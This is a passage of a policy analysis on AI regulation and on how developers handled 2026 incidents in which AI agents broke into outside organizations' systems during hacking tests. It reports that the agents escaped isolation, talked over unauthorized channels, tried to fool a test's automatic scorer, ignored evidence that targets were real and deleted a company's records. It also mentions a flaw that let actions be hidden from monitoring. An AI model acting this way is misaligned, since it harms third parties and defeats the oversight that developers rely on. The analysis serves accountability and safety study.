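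The objection that laws go out of date is strong when a statute contains test questions or scores, but it is weak against most of what the states have passed. A duty to report incidents, admit an auditor or tell the truth about safety won't become outdated because models improve. The laws also provide for some revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature has to adopt them. New York gave a new office the power to write some rules itself, which should be faster. Khan points out that changing binding rules requires public consultation, which slows regulators down but also makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

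American states have arguably fixed too little in statute so far. A legislature could require a developer to stop when a model crosses the developer's own threshold without adequate safeguards, and leave a body to revise that threshold. The threshold could then change with the science, while the developer's promise to stop would be harder to withdraw.

### Who faces no threat

| Participant | What it risks by not cooperating | How much it has to fear |
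|---|---|---|
| Large developer selling in the EU | A large fine, or an order to withdraw a model | A lot on paper, though enforcement is slow |
| Large developer under US state laws | Fines of $1 million to $3 million and a lawsuit by the state | Little, apart from bad publicity |
| Developer that refuses the federal review | Nothing in the order; perhaps lost contracts or informal pressure | Unclear |
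| Small developer that publishes its weights | Usually nothing under the main state duties; the EU's Act if it offers the model there | Little in practice |
| Smaller state | Loss of chips, investment or access to models, if a larger state made these conditional on safety | Possibly a lot |
| The US and China | No agreed penalty | Almost nothing |

Chinese developers also face binding rules at home, including a requirement to register AI services open to the public. Those rules mostly concern content. They constrain companies in China but not the Chinese government, which can change them whenever it likes.

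The leading states face no penalty default. Nobody can grey-list the US or China for letting their developers take risks, because the countries that would have to impose the penalty depend on American models and chips, or on Chinese trade. The Netherlands has some power over both in theory, because it is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it has used that power mainly against China, at American urging.

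American chip controls hurt China, but they are a poor penalty default. A penalty default has to go away if the other side cooperates, but the US limits chip sales to keep its lead. China could adopt every safety practice in the Seoul commitments and still not get the chips, so it gains nothing from the US by complying and has good reason to suspect that safety talks are another way of holding it back.

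The US also cannot simply repeat its part in the ozone talks, because this time it would have to be the one threatened. American voters and courts are better placed to threaten their government than any foreign state is. A serious accident might frighten both governments enough to take the place of a threat, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but neither can use an accident to bargain with the other before it happens.

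## How the arrangements performed in the 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems without permission. Most of these incidents happened while a developer or its contractor was testing how well a model could hack. A company that discovers such an incident has obvious reasons to keep quiet, so the incidents are a fairly good test of whether developers will be open even when it embarrasses them, and cautious even when it is expensive.

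### Who found out, and when

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Those affected heard | Public | Known lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days to discovery, none to notice, 1 more to publication |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | 12–16 weeks to discovery, 3 days to notice, 3 more to publication |
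| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | September | 6–8 months to discovery |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | None |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | 3–5 months from event to publication |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | 10–14 weeks from event to notice |

Agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

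OpenAI and Anthropic told most of the victims within days of discovering the incidents. Their long delays came before discovery, so a legal duty to report within a few days of discovery would have made little difference in these cases. Better monitoring would have helped much more. Nobody outside Meta and Google can tell whether those companies' delays came before or after discovery. Google might have known since May or found out shortly before it confirmed the incidents.

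The table is also far from complete. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The nine days in the table make OpenAI look better than the fuller record does. In late May an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorized channel to communicate and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging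 Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning in these tests, though it already did so in many training runs and in most internal coding work. This monitoring would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

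OpenAI did not clearly break a promise. None of the eight White House commitments requires a company to seal off its test environments, and the promises of 2023 and 2024 mostly concern what a company does before it releases a model. All four companies had promised the White House that they would attack their own models to find dangers. Most of the escapes happened during tests of this kind, so the companies were arguably keeping that promise when they created a danger that no promise clearly covered.

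### How one disclosure led to another

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents by the following day. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, the models had internet access although their instructions said they had none. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the review.

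One developer reported a failure, and a competitor checked whether it had the same problem and then urged others to check too, all without a coordinating body having to arrange it. This is close to what experimentalists hope for.

Learning from incidents went much less smoothly after that. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said that a Meta model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident only after this report, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in the Anthropic case. Irregular had also set up Meta's tests. Meta would not say more about what its model had done, according to NPR (2026).

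Google confirmed its three incidents in September, again after a press report, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that they too had happened in tests by Irregular. Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, which gave Irregular and its other clients good reason to look for the same error. They may have done so promptly without saying so publicly, but that would have done little to help others learn from it.

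On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so preventing those actions would have required more than sealing the environment properly.

### What outside investigators found

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

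The investigators also disagreed somewhat with OpenAI about the cause. OpenAI's reports emphasize that the agents were looking for answers to their test questions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew mainly out of the agents' efforts to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

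The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their review mostly covered one week in July and excluded the earlier warning signs, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but they could not judge why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue, which the company had the most reason to present favorably.

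Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find the fourth incident, from January. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that their first search had missed, and the incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. After a more careful analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. The later account also mentions that one model had deleted records at a real company, a fact the July post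 had left out.

Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself, but the correction is a good argument against relying on a company's first account. METR and Anthropic have agreed on an eight-week investigation, which they can extend. It gives METR access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, an arrangement METR would like to become normal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers breaking out of tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

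### The pauses and how they ended

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. Companies rarely cite their own thresholds when delaying something valuable, so this is some of the better evidence that safety frameworks can affect conduct.

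The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It now trains its frontier models offline, using stored copies of web pages (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

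The public learned the details on 23 October from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore resumed training largely on its own judgement that its systems were safe enough.

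Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The tests and most of the training had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before anyone knew of the incidents, and had found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. The company showed restraint without visible outside pressure, but Claude Mythos 5 still went on to attack real systems.

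These pauses were short and mainly meant to repair security. OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model may have been more costly. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the decision is very close to what companies promised in Seoul, though outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it released.

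### Which rules changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the activity and let it continue.

Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before each evaluation. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits, make sure every task has a solution, and watch the run as it happens. The request presumably covers government institutes as well as contractors, so a developer would, oddly, be setting conditions for the public body that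 tests it. The conditions are sensible, but an institute would be in a stronger position if it had first agreed on them with its counterparts.

The advice about solvable tasks also suggests a revision to ExploitGym, the shared hacking benchmark that OpenAI's models were taking. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized channel during the incident, 93 per cent were among these 198. Faulty tasks usually just distort a benchmark's scores, but here they seem to have encouraged agents to look for a way out of the test.

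Anthropic has already built new tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic used OpenAI's published account for some of these tests, so at least some knowledge passed between the rivals.

It is less clear that any standard shared by several developers changed. The closest candidate is the White House Accord's promise to keep models from hacking into systems, but a company could claim to comply whether it adopted OpenAI's 30-minute rule, Anthropic's checks or neither.

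### What the companies did under pressure

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the attack to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports, so silence would have been very risky once OpenAI knew. OpenAI chose more freely when it invited outside investigators. Anthropic also chose more freely when it searched for incidents, though it knew that journalists and officials would now be asking every developer the same question. The press played the largest part in Meta's and Google's admissions.

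Official inquiries had less visible effect. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in August and complained on 2 September that it had withheld its logs and failed to answer most of his questions fully. One question was whether there had been incidents beyond the three, and there had been. Anthropic later published a full transcript of one incident and the results of experiments Casar had asked about, but even before he first wrote, it had promised to release a transcript. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, which would be binding.

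Investors' influence is the hardest to see. Anthropic's planned share sale could have encouraged it to disclose a serious incident, because hiding one from investors is risky, or to hide it, because disclosure is costly.

### Two readings of the same record

On a favourable reading, the companies were unusually open. OpenAI published an account of its own missed alerts, and Anthropic notified victims who had not noticed the intrusions. Both stopped valuable work for weeks. Companies in most other industries would probably not publish this much about their own failures so soon.

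On an unfavourable reading, four leading developers failed at something basic. The earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Three of the developers had trouble with the same contractor. OpenAI had another escape in September, after spending much of the summer strengthening its defences. The companies wrote their own safety frameworks and chose which activities to monitor, and they left out the tests in which their models had the fewest safeguards.

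The evidence on prevention favours the view that the arrangements performed poorly. The record on openness is mixed, because almost all the praise belongs to OpenAI and Anthropic, and even they controlled much of what outsiders could examine. But OpenAI did learn something. In June its staff saw an alert and let the test continue, while in September the company stopped training its most capable models after an apparently much smaller escape.
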